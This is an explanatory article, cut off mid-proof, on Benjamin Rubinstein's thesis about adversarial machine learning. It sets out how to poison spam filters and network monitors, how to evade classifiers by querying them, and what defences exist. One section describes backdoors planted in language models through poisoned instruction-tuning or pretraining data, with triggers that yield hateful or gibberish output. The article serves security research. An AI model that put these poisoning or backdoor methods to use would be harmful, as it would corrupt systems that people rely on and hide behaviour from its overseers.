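# Benjamin Rubinstein's PhD thesis "Secure Learning and Learning for Security"

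## What the thesis set out to do

*Secure Learning and Learning for Security* is Benjamin Rubinstein's 2010 PhD dissertation in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers the overlap between computer security and machine learning, in which programs find their own rules in data. Rubinstein asks how such programs perform when someone is trying to make them fail, and how they can help people defend or attack computer systems. His case studies range from an email spam filter to the source code of the Firefox web browser. This account is based on the dissertation's abstract and on the papers that Rubinstein and his co-authors published about the same results.

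### Training data, classifiers and errors

Most of the learning systems in the thesis are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of some item, an email for instance, and returns a label such as "spam" or "not spam". No programmer writes out the rule that connects the two. A learning algorithm picks the rule from a range of candidates by looking at training data, usually a stock of past items that already carry the right labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the choice as a minimisation:

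f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training item, yᵢ is its label, F is the set of candidate rules, and ℓ is the loss, which is zero when the rule predicts the label correctly and positive otherwise. The algorithm chooses the rule with the smallest total loss on the training data.

A classifier's accuracy on old items is a good guide to its accuracy on new ones only if the new items resemble the old. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that later items come from the same distribution as the training items. An adversary can violate it by planting items in the training data or by altering the items that the trained classifier has to judge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a field overview that Rubinstein co-wrote, treats violations of stationarity as the fundamental weakness of learning algorithms.

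In security work, "positive" means harmful. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. A spam filter with a high false positive rate hides ordinary mail until the user switches it off. A network monitor with a high false negative rate often raises no alarm when an attack goes through.

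Both halves of the thesis involve a kind of classifier called the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM treats each item as a point in space, with one coordinate for each measured feature. For email, a feature might be whether a given word is present. In the simplest case, the SVM separates the two classes with a flat boundary, placed so that the gap between the boundary and the nearest training points is as wide as possible. A list of weights, one per feature, then describes the whole classifier. When no flat boundary separates the classes well, the SVM maps the points into a larger space of transformed features and draws a flat boundary there, which corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. The user sets the transformation by choosing a function called a kernel, and some common kernels correspond to infinitely many transformed features.

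### The two halves

Rubinstein set out to study what an adversary can do to a machine learning system ("secure learning") and how defenders and attackers can use machine learning to secure or break into other systems ("learning for security"). He studies the first because learning systems already run web search, online advertising, finance and health services, where people stand to gain by cheating them. He studies the second because security would benefit from defences that adapt, and attackers could use learning too.

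The first half deals with three classes of attack:

- Poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with training data so that the learner learns the wrong thing. Rubinstein studies it in a spam filter and in a monitor that looks for unusual traffic on a network.
- Evasion, in which the adversary leaves the trained classifier as it is and searches, by sending it queries, for a version of a harmful item that it fails to flag.
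- Breach of confidentiality, in which the adversary inspects a released classifier to find out about the examples behind it. The defence here is differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training example changes the probability of any output by at most a bounded factor.

The second half contains two applications. For the defender, Rubinstein models a security officer who reallocates a budget in response to past attacks, and shows that over time this reactive approach does about as well as the best fixed plan. For the attacker, he trains an SVM to identify which recent changes to Firefox's public code are security fixes, before the project has announced them or shipped them to users.

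The two halves of the thesis are less symmetrical than its title suggests. The first half covers attacks on a learner fairly systematically, from training to use to the release of the result. The second half gives two examples, linked mainly by their use of learning, and another author could have chosen different ones. The halves are still connected, because any defence that learns could itself be a target for the attacks in the first half.

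### The Berkeley group

Peter Bartlett is the advisor named on the dissertation's record in eScholarship, the University of California's online repository. Rubinstein also worked with Anthony Joseph's group in the RAD Lab (a Berkeley laboratory for distributed computer systems), with Dawn Song and with Intel Research Berkeley, according to a student-era profile, Siebel Scholars' *Benjamin Rubinstein*. Joseph and J. D. Tygar, both co-authors with Rubinstein, led the work on the security of learning.

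That work began before Rubinstein joined it. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) traces it to an email virus detector built with Joseph and three others. The detector scanned outgoing mail for signs that a machine inside the network was infected, and in tests it classified about 99% of messages correctly. Its designers had never considered that an attacker might contaminate the training data.

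Nelson's master's thesis of 2005 took up that oversight with a much simpler detector. It draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the average of its training points and flags anything outside. Suppose the attacker wants the sphere to move until it covers some harmful point. The best tactic is to feed in points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target, so that each retraining drags the average a little further that way. If the detector started with N points and never discards any, then moving it a distance D takes at least

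N(e^(D/R) − 1)

planted points. For a shift of three radii that comes to about nineteen times the original training set, and this holds even for an attacker who knows everything about the detector and controls all the new data. The result favours the defender, but at a price, since a detector that keeps all its old data also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes.

The group's work led to three overlapping dissertations within about two years. Barreno's *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), written with Tygar as chair and Joseph on the committee, contains a classification of attacks, the attacks on the spam filter, and a defence against email viruses. Nelson's thesis, written under Joseph with Tygar and Bartlett on the committee, covers the same classification, the spam filter, the network monitor and evasion. Most of what Rubinstein says about poisoning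 and evasion therefore has a counterpart in Nelson's thesis, but the privacy results and the whole second half of Rubinstein's thesis do not.

Credit for the shared studies belongs to the group that did them. The 2008 paper on the spam filter has nine authors, including Barreno, Nelson and Rubinstein. Barreno thanks Rubinstein for help with the later stages of the research, and Nelson writes that Barreno's and Rubinstein's ideas and hard work made his own dissertation possible.

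### Sorting the attacks

The group described attacks on learning systems using a shared taxonomy, which Barreno and colleagues introduced in 2006 in a paper that Rubinstein did not co-author. The taxonomy classifies attacks by three properties.

Influence describes whether an attack changes the training data. A causative attack does, and so changes what the system learns. An exploratory attack targets the classifier after training, for instance by probing it.

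Security violation describes the kind of damage an attack does. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the classifier as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, typically by blocking legitimate items.

An attack's specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker is concerned with one item or a few, to indiscriminate, where any error of the right kind will do. The 2006 paper describes this as a sliding scale, but treating it as binary gives two options for each of three properties, which makes the eight classes that Barreno counts.

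The group also describes the contest as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, perhaps knowing which one, chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data that arrives later. The algorithm then learns from the resulting training data and makes predictions on the later data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not corrupt the training data. The group generally assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, following the old rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy.

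Privacy had no place in the 2006 scheme. Barreno and colleagues did mention attacks that make a learner give away information about its internal state, but their table of attacks has columns for integrity and availability only. Huang and colleagues added privacy in 2011 as a third kind of violation, and discussed it separately because they considered it different in nature from the other two. With that addition, all of the attacks in the first half of Rubinstein's thesis find a place:

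| Attack | Influence | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the spam filter | Causative | Availability |
| Poisoning the network monitor | Causative | Integrity |
| Evading a trained classifier | Exploratory | Integrity |
| Learning about the training data | Exploratory or causative | Privacy |

To breach privacy, an attacker may only probe a released classifier, but one who also controls part of the training data may use that control to learn about the rest. Attacks within a row differ in specificity. The group devised two attacks against the spam filter, one to block a victim's legitimate mail in general and one to block a particular message.

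The taxonomy also helped the group decide what to study. Real spammers mostly disguise their messages to get past a filter. These are exploratory integrity attacks, which researchers had already studied at length. Barreno used the taxonomy to find less-studied areas and chose attacks that corrupt a filter's training data to deny the user service. The abstract of Rubinstein's thesis describes no study of one combination in the taxonomy, attacks that make a trained classifier unusable without touching its training data.

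### What became of the framing

The 2011 overview grew out of a talk that Tygar gave in 2010 about SecML, the Berkeley project on secure learning. In it, Huang and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as the design of learning algorithms that can resist sophisticated attacks and the study of what attackers can and cannot do, which also describes the first half of Rubinstein's thesis. The paper covers the spam filter, the network monitor, evasion and private SVMs, but its 65 references include neither the reactive defence nor the Firefox study.

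Four of its five authors later wrote a book with the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, Cambridge University Press, 2019). Chapters 5 to 8 closely follow the first half of the thesis, covering the spam filter, the network monitor, private SVMs and evasion in turn. Chapter 4 is on Nelson's sphere. The book has no chapter on either of the two applications in the second half of Rubinstein's thesis. Its introduction discusses using learning to catch spam, viruses and intruders, but mainly to explain why the security of learners matters.

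The closest the book comes to keeping this material is a section of about three pages on repeated learning games, part of which covers their use in security. Nelson's dissertation has a section with the same heading, about a defender who combines the predictions of several classifiers to keep regret low. Regret is how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight, and Rubinstein's reactive defence draws on the same theory. The table of contents lists no comparable section for the Firefox study. One likely reason is that the taxonomy that organises the book covers attacks on learners, and in the Firefox study the attacker is the one using the learner.

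The group's categories have lasted better than the two-way plan. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on systems that make predictions, and adds categories for generative AI, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. In a presentation of the scheme, Vassilev lists an attacker's goals as availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, the same three that the Berkeley group used in 2011.

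Rubinstein spent four years in industrial research laboratories and joined the University of Melbourne in 2013. He is now Professor in AI Safety there, according to Building 4.0 CRC's *Nominee Director Prof. Ben Rubinstein*. The university's *Prof Ben Rubinstein* page lists a 2025 research contract on attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

In between, a project drew on both halves of the thesis. Kumar's (2016) profile for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*, describes a recommended grant of $98,532 for software that attacks learning systems in order to test them. The software treats evading a classifier as an optimisation problem, looking for the change to an input that best serves the attacker within set limits. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that helps most, and moves back inside the limits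 whenever a step overshoots them. Automatic differentiation works out the direction from the classifier's code, so nobody has to redo the mathematics by hand for each new system. That was much of the appeal for Rubinstein, who worried that existing tests were too theoretical for security staff to use. In one demonstration, his group altered a photograph of a face until a recognition program identified it as a different person. A later paper from the project, *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017), examines how reliable this step-by-step method is.

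Rubinstein compared using the software to walking around a castle to look for holes in the walls and places where the moat is too shallow. He did not expect it to remove the attacker's natural advantage. He told Kumar that an attacker "only needs to succeed at one point", while the defender has to succeed everywhere. This is consistent with the thesis's good news about reactive defence, because that result compares a defender who reacts with one who follows the best fixed plan against the same attacker, and both could lose a great deal.

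## Poisoning the training data of a spam filter and a network monitor

The spam filter and the network monitor in Rubinstein's poisoning studies both retrain regularly on data that has recently passed through them. This keeps them up to date, but it also lets anyone who can send an email or push traffic through the network add to the training data.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns from the words in past mail. It splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (seen only in legitimate mail) and 1 (seen only in spam). In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, gave a formula for the raw score of a token w that amounts to

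P(w) = [N_S(w)/N_S] / [N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set (H stands for "ham", slang for legitimate mail), and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain w. The raw score is the share of spam containing w divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail containing w. SpamBayes then pulls this score towards a preset value, strongly if few training messages contain w and hardly at all if many do.

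SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It treats the tokens as independent evidence and combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging the results of several statistical tests. This gives a number H, which is near 1 when the token scores are high, and a number S, which is near 1 when they are low. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

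### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

The Berkeley group assumed that the attacker can send mail on which the victim's filter will later train, and that this mail is always labeled "spam". This labeling restriction on the attacker is realistic because the messages are unwanted. The messages contain words from ordinary correspondence, so a filter trained on them treats those words as evidence of spam and starts to block mail that the user wants.

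The group tested two versions of the attack. A dictionary attack uses a huge vocabulary to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the victim stops using it. A focused attack uses words that the attacker expects in one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, to block that message. Nelson and colleagues showed that both are the same optimal attack for attackers who know different things. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every word, while one who knows the target message needs only the words in it.

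Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 more, about 1% of the total. Each of the attacker's messages contains both words below.

| | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Raw score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09, then 0.23 |
| Rare word | 5 | 0, then 101 | 0, then 0.95 |

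The common word still indicates legitimate mail, because the 500 legitimate messages containing it outweigh the planted ones. The rare word appears in only five legitimate messages, so it becomes a strong sign of spam. Any given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next day's mail, but as Huang and colleagues note, most messages contain several rare words. An attacker who corrupts all the rare words at once will therefore affect a lot of mail.

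### Results for the filter

The group ran its experiments on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 real emails, somewhat more than half of them spam. The main tests used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and ten-fold validation, in which the experimenters divide the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine.

When the attacker controlled 1% of the training set, the false positive rate rose to 40%, according to the abstract of Rubinstein's thesis. The 2008 paper gives 36% for an attack that used 90,000 words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and Nelson's dissertation gives 37%. The 40% is probably the same result rounded up. These figures seem to include legitimate mail marked "unsure", which the group considered nearly as bad for the user as legitimate mail marked as spam.

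The choice of words mattered a lot. Nelson reports 18% for an English dictionary of nearly 100,000 words and 19% for just the 25,000 most common Usenet words, which include slang and misspellings. A hypothetical attack containing every possible token reached 96%.

In the focused attack, the attacker planted 300 messages in an inbox of 5,000 (6%). When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, but the experiment used only 20 targets. Nelson later repeated it with 200 trials and longer targets, and found the attack more effective. If the attacker knew half the words, 101 planted messages in an inbox of 10,000 changed the classification more than 90% of the time.

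The "1%" understates the size of the attack, as the group itself pointed out, because messages that contain a whole dictionary are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the 90,000-word Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail put together. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. He also noted that the idea for a similar attack had been public for four years and that he had not seen spammers use it. Nelson answers the first point by noting that an attacker can spread the dictionary over more and smaller messages. In response to the second, he prints several emails that colleagues had received, full of rare words and with nothing to sell, which look very much like such attacks. Far too few of them arrived to poison a large commercial filter.

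### Defending the filter

The group's main defence is called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI trains small test filters with and without it and compares how well they classify a set of known messages. If the new message makes classification too much worse, RONI leaves it out of the training set.

RONI caught every dictionary message in the tests. In inboxes of about 1,000 messages, a 1% Usenet attack left the filter recognising only 47% of legitimate mail, and RONI restored this to 95%. With no attack under way, RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, but 87% of spam instead of 80%. RONI also has to train several filters for every message it checks, and it may reject a new kind of spam just because it looks unfamiliar.

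RONI did little against focused attacks because it measures harm on mail that the defender already has, while a focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

A second defence keeps the planted messages in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the ranking of messages may stay the same. The group trained a filter on half of the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but at just 1% contamination it marked nearly all spam as "unsure", which leaves the user to sort it.

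### How the network monitor models traffic

The second study is about a monitor that checks a backbone network, a large network that carries traffic between cities, for sudden floods of data meant to knock a victim offline. The test data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. Traffic from each node to every node, including itself, makes 144 flows. The monitor cannot measure these flows directly. Every five minutes it receives the total traffic on each of 54 links, and each total combines many flows.

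Principal components analysis (PCA) treats each set of 54 readings as a point in a 54-dimensional space and finds the direction in which the points vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. On Abilene, four directions account for most of the variation, because traffic on the links rises and falls together in daily and weekly cycles. The monitor treats variation along these four directions as normal. It splits each new set of readings into a part that lies along them and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

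A flood on one flow usually produces a large remainder. But variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme readings can strongly influence the directions that PCA picks. An attacker who plans a flood can exploit this by first sending erratic extra traffic, which the group calls chaff, along the same route. Traffic on the route then varies a great deal, so one of the "normal" directions tilts towards it, and the later flood leaves only a small remainder.

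The spammer has to use thousands of words because an email either contains a word or does not, which limits the influence of any single word. But traffic on a link can take any value up to the link's capacity, so an attacker can poison the network monitor by making large changes to a few measurements.

### What chaff does to the monitor

The group trained the monitor on one week of Abilene traffic and tested it on the next, simulating a flood on every flow in every five-minute window. They chose two weeks in which the monitor did particularly well. Without poisoning, it missed 3.67% of the floods. Rubinstein's abstract reports that chaff increasing traffic by only 10% raised this false negative rate sevenfold. The 10% is the increase in average traffic on the links along the poisoned route, not in the whole network.

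Knowing more about the traffic helped the attacker, but less than one might expect. Nelson's dissertation compares three attackers. The first knows nothing, adds chaff at random, and gains least. The second can see the traffic on a single entry link and adds chaff when that link is already busy, which gets 28% of floods past the monitor at the 10% level. The third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere, which gets 38% past. No real attacker could know that much, but the group included this case to find the limit of this kind of attack. The single-link attacker comes fairly close to that limit.

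An attacker who spreads the poisoning over several weeks can do the same damage with less disturbance. In this "boiling frog" attack, the chaff grows a little each week. The monitor retrains weekly and discards any readings it has flagged, but training on the chaff that remains makes it less likely to flag the next week's. The group tried schedules that raised traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 15% the monitor missed over 70% of floods after three weeks, and at 5% it missed half. To make it miss half in a single week, an attacker would have had to raise traffic by about 18%. On the three slower schedules the monitor discarded only about 5% of the chaff. These tests used simulated traffic, because the real six-month record changed so much from week to week that the monitor often did badly even without an attacker.

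By contrast, an attacker needed a lot of malicious data to move Nelson's sphere far, because it never discarded old data. The monitor learns only from the previous week's data, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh a growing stock of legitimate data.

### ANTIDOTE

As a defence, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, kept the general design of the monitor and replaced the statistics inside it. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions in which the data has a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. For a list of numbers r₁, …, r_T this is

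MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

One enormous reading can make the variance as large as the attacker likes, but it barely moves a median. An attacker has to control half of the data to push the median absolute deviation (MAD) to an arbitrary value. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to find the centre of the data and to set the alarm threshold. No efficient exact method exists for finding the best directions under the MAD, so the detector searches a grid of candidates.

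At any level of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original monitor. On a summary measure of the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms, ANTIDOTE was very slightly worse with no poisoning, but better with as little as 5% chaff. Beyond 20% chaff, the original monitor was close to random guessing. Under the two slowest boiling-frog schedules, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. Under the two faster ones, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it detected more of the growing chaff and excluded it from training.

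This is good evidence that ANTIDOTE withstands the attacks in the study, but the group designed all of them against the original monitor. The all-knowing attacker did the most damage to PCA and the least to ANTIDOTE, presumably because the chaff was tailored to PCA. Nelson lists the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question.

### When the attacker plans for the defence

*Antidote* was among the earliest studies of poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* lists it as one of only three earlier works, all on simple anomaly detectors, but leaves out the work on the spam filter. Later researchers took up the question that Nelson had left open, though for data filters in general.

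In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) tested five filters that remove suspicious items before training. The filters stopped all the attacks they found in earlier work, none of which had taken filtering into account. They then designed attacks to get past the filters. They placed poisoned points close together so that the points made each other look normal, and they treated the filters' rules as constraints when searching for the most damaging points. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised an SVM's error on a spam dataset from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

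Koh and colleagues credit one of the five defences to Rubinstein's 2009 paper. That defence discards points that lie far from the main directions of the data, but it finds those directions in the ordinary way, without ANTIDOTE's medians. Neither ANTIDOTE nor RONI was among the five, so the result does not directly refute the Berkeley defences. It does make their test results less reassuring, because neither was tested against an attacker who had planned for it. However, Koh and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data and the defender's training procedure.

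A defender can escape this contest with a guarantee that covers every attack up to a stated size. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes a family of methods that certify one prediction at a time against an attacker who may insert, delete or modify training items. Several of them use a vote. In the simplest, the defender splits the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes the majority prediction. A planted item lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the classifiers vote 60 to 40, nine planted items cannot overturn the result, whatever they contain. Researchers measure such defences by the share of test items whose predictions are both correct and certified. The drawback is that each classifier trains on only a small part of the data.

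Rubinstein returned to poisoning with *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), written with Shijie Liu, Andrew Cullen and others. It offers improved certificates for individual predictions, and its title refers to the 2009 detector. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites the 2023 paper among earlier work on certified defences.

### Backdoors and language models

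A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Like the focused attack on SpamBayes, it does no visible harm on ordinary inputs, so standard tests tend to miss it.

Rubinstein has co-written several studies of backdoors in language systems. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a backdoor planted in a multilingual large language model through one or two languages also works in others. The researchers poisoned the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. In one test they corrupted a fifth of the examples in a single language, 1.7% of the whole set, so that a trigger, a harmless sentence at the end of a request, would produce a fixed hateful reply. On BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the trigger worked over 99% of the time in the poisoned language, but its success in other languages depended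 on which language was poisoned. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese together gave an average success rate of 71% across the 12 languages tested. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack's success rate averaged 99% across 26 languages.

The transfer between languages may be less general than it appears from these numbers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simplified version of the experiment on three other models, with a tenth of one language's examples poisoned. The trigger never worked in an unpoisoned language. Both the models and the set-up differed, so it is hard to tell which caused the different result.

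In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a trigger that would make them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack.

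SpamBayes is a far simpler learner, but the way it learns from rare words may partly explain why the percentage matters so little. Clean data can correct a false association with a word only if it contains that word, and a well-chosen trigger rarely appears in clean text. More clean data does help somewhat if it comes after the poisoning. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text alone, a similar backdoor slowly weakened.

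Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether more specific backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. After the last stage of that training, one type of poison still worked in 12.5% of triggered attempts on the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and in about 1% on the smallest. None of the models produced the planted output on a standard set of prompts without the trigger once the further training had begun.

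## Attacks on a trained classifier: evading it and learning its training data

The other two attacks in the thesis's first half, evasion and breach of confidentiality, target a classifier that has already been trained. The attacker queries the classifier or inspects a published copy, and does not need to tamper with the training data.

### The evasion problem

Suppose a filter blocks a spammer's message, and the spammer wants to change the message as little as possible until it gets through. The spammer can open an account with the same email provider, send test messages to it, and see which ones the filter blocks. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek posed this problem in 2005 and solved it for linear classifiers, whose boundary is flat. Their method uses the test results to reconstruct the boundary, then finds the smallest change that crosses it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the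 theory to a much larger family of classifiers in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010).

They treat each item as a point with D features. If xᴬ is the item that the attacker would ideally send, the cost of sending x instead is

A(x) = (Σ_d c_d |x_d − xᴬ_d|^p)^(1/p)

where c_d is the price of changing feature d. With p = 1 the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, which suits email, and a link to the spammer's own site would carry a high weight. With p = 2 and equal weights it is ordinary straight-line distance. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost at which any unflagged item exists. The attacker wants an unflagged item that costs at most (1 + ε) times the MAC, and wants to find it with few queries.

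The results cover convex-inducing classifiers, which split the space into a flagged and an unflagged region, at least one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A flat boundary makes both regions convex. Nelson's sphere has a convex unflagged region, and so does a bounded version of the PCA network monitor.

### Searching in many directions at once

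When the flagged region is convex and p = 1, the points that cost exactly C form a diamond around the target. The diamond has 2D corners, two for each of the D features, and each corner changes only that feature, up or down. If the classifier flags every corner, it also flags everything inside the diamond, because the flagged region is convex, so the MAC is at least C. If it does not flag some corner, the attacker has an item of cost C that evades detection, so the MAC is at most C. The attacker then tests a new cost halfway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of their product.

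For example, suppose there are two features, so the diamond has four corners. The MAC is 6, but the attacker knows only that it lies between 1 and 16. The attacker will accept an item that costs up to 20% more than the MAC.

| Round | Cost tested | Answers | Bounds on the MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | All four corners flagged | 4 to 16 |
| 2 | 8 | One corner unflagged | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 5.66 | All four corners flagged | 5.66 to 8 |
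| 4 | 6.73 | One corner unflagged | 5.66 to 6.73 |

After four rounds and at most 16 queries, the attacker has an unflagged item that costs 6.73. With 100 features there would be 200 corners, and four rounds would take at most 800 queries. The attacker can save some of these queries by dropping directions. Once one corner is unflagged at some cost, the attacker can drop any direction still flagged at that cost, because every lower-cost item in that direction is flagged too.

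The item this search finds differs from the target in only one feature. When the costs of individual changes add up and the flagged region is convex, no combination of changes costs less than the best single change.

Checking corners does not work when only the unflagged region is convex, because that region may touch the side of the diamond and miss every corner. Nelson and colleagues therefore adapted a randomised method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala to find out whether any unflagged item lies in the diamond, meaning that it has cost C or less. The attacker collects random points from the unflagged region by a random walk. Each step picks a direction and jumps to a random unflagged place along that line. If one of the points is in the diamond, the search has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker averages the points to estimate the centre of the region, cuts the region in two through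 that centre, and discards the side that cannot contain an item in the diamond. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. The attacker repeats this process until they find such an item or can be fairly sure that none exists.

This method works for any p of at least 1, but the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. For 100 features that is on the order of ten billion, so the method is efficient mainly in the theoretical sense that the number of queries is polynomial in D.

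### How the cost measure changes the difficulty

Let L be the number of halving rounds, which was four in the example. When the flagged region is convex, the basic search needs on the order of L × D queries, about as many as Lowd and Meek's method needs for linear classifiers alone. A refined version follows one direction for about √L steps before it checks the others, and needs on the order of L + √L × D queries. No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of L and D, so the refined search is close to the best possible.

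The search works equally well for p below 1. The paper's lower bound applies only to convex costs, where p is at least 1, so the paper establishes a near-match between the upper and lower bounds only at p = 1. In his abstract, however, Rubinstein describes the bounds as almost matching for all p up to 1.

Above p = 1 the problem becomes much harder. With p = 2, the points of equal cost form a sphere, which has no corners. Knowing that the classifier flags a set of points on the sphere only settles the region between those points, and the sphere bulges out beyond it everywhere else. An unflagged patch could lie in any of the bulges. To rule this out, the attacker needs at least

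[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and ε = 0.2, that is more than 10²⁵, compared with 800 at p = 1. An attacker who is willing to pay a little over ten times the MAC can go back to the 200 single-feature directions. For other values of p above 1, good approximations also take exponentially many queries, but nobody had settled how rough an approximation must be before it becomes easy.

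These bounds are for the worst classifier in the family, and they assume that the attacker learns about it only from yes-or-no answers. They don't guarantee that any particular classifier is hard to evade, especially if the attacker knows its inner workings.

### Evading without a map of the boundary

Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. Evasion can take far fewer because the attacker needs only one item that is nearly optimal for every classifier consistent with the answers so far. Those classifiers can still disagree about most of the space. A defender therefore can't assume that a classifier is hard to evade just because its boundary is too complicated to copy.

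The convexity assumption excludes many classifiers that people use. An SVM with a curved boundary may have no convex region, and Nelson and colleagues list such SVMs as an open problem, along with classifiers that keep learning while the attacker queries them. They also assume the attacker can query any point in the feature space, whereas a real spammer has to send emails and work out which email would produce the desired features, perhaps without knowing what all the features are. The queries also cluster around the target, which makes the attacker's intentions easy to guess. For these reasons, they present their algorithms as a way for analysts to measure a filter's weaknesses, more than as a practical attack.

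### Releasing an SVM without exposing its training data

An SVM with a curved boundary is usually stored with complete copies of some of its training examples. If those examples are medical records, publishing the classifier also reveals those records. In *Learning in a Large Function Space*, Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) designed two methods for releasing an SVM with differential privacy.

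They assume a very well-informed attacker, who knows the learning method and every training example except one. Such an attacker could try out each candidate for the missing example, retrain, and see which result matches the published classifier. The defence is to add random noise before publishing. A release method M is β-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one example and any output t,

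ln [Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ β

With β = 0.1, swapping one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11, so the output is very weak evidence about that example.

Pure noise would satisfy this definition, so the paper also requires the private SVM to be useful. An SVM computes a score for each item and predicts a class from the score's sign. The private version is (ε, δ)-useful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its scores are within ε of the ordinary SVM's for every item in a chosen region. Here ε bounds the gap between scores and is unrelated to the attacker's costs above.

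The first method is for SVMs with a finite number of features, F. Training picks the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ))

where n is the number of training examples, f_w(xᵢ) is the score of example i, and C sets how much training errors matter. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, and it also keeps the solution stable when one example changes. Let w and w′ be the solutions for two databases that differ in one example. The proof that they are close has three steps:

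1. Comparing the conditions that make w and w′ optimal gives (n/2C)‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2L × (largest difference between their scores). L now stands for the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the score, which is 1 for the standard SVM loss.
2. If no item's feature vector is longer than κ, the scores differ by at most κ‖w − w′‖. Substituting this and dividing by ‖w − w′‖ gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 4LCκ/n.
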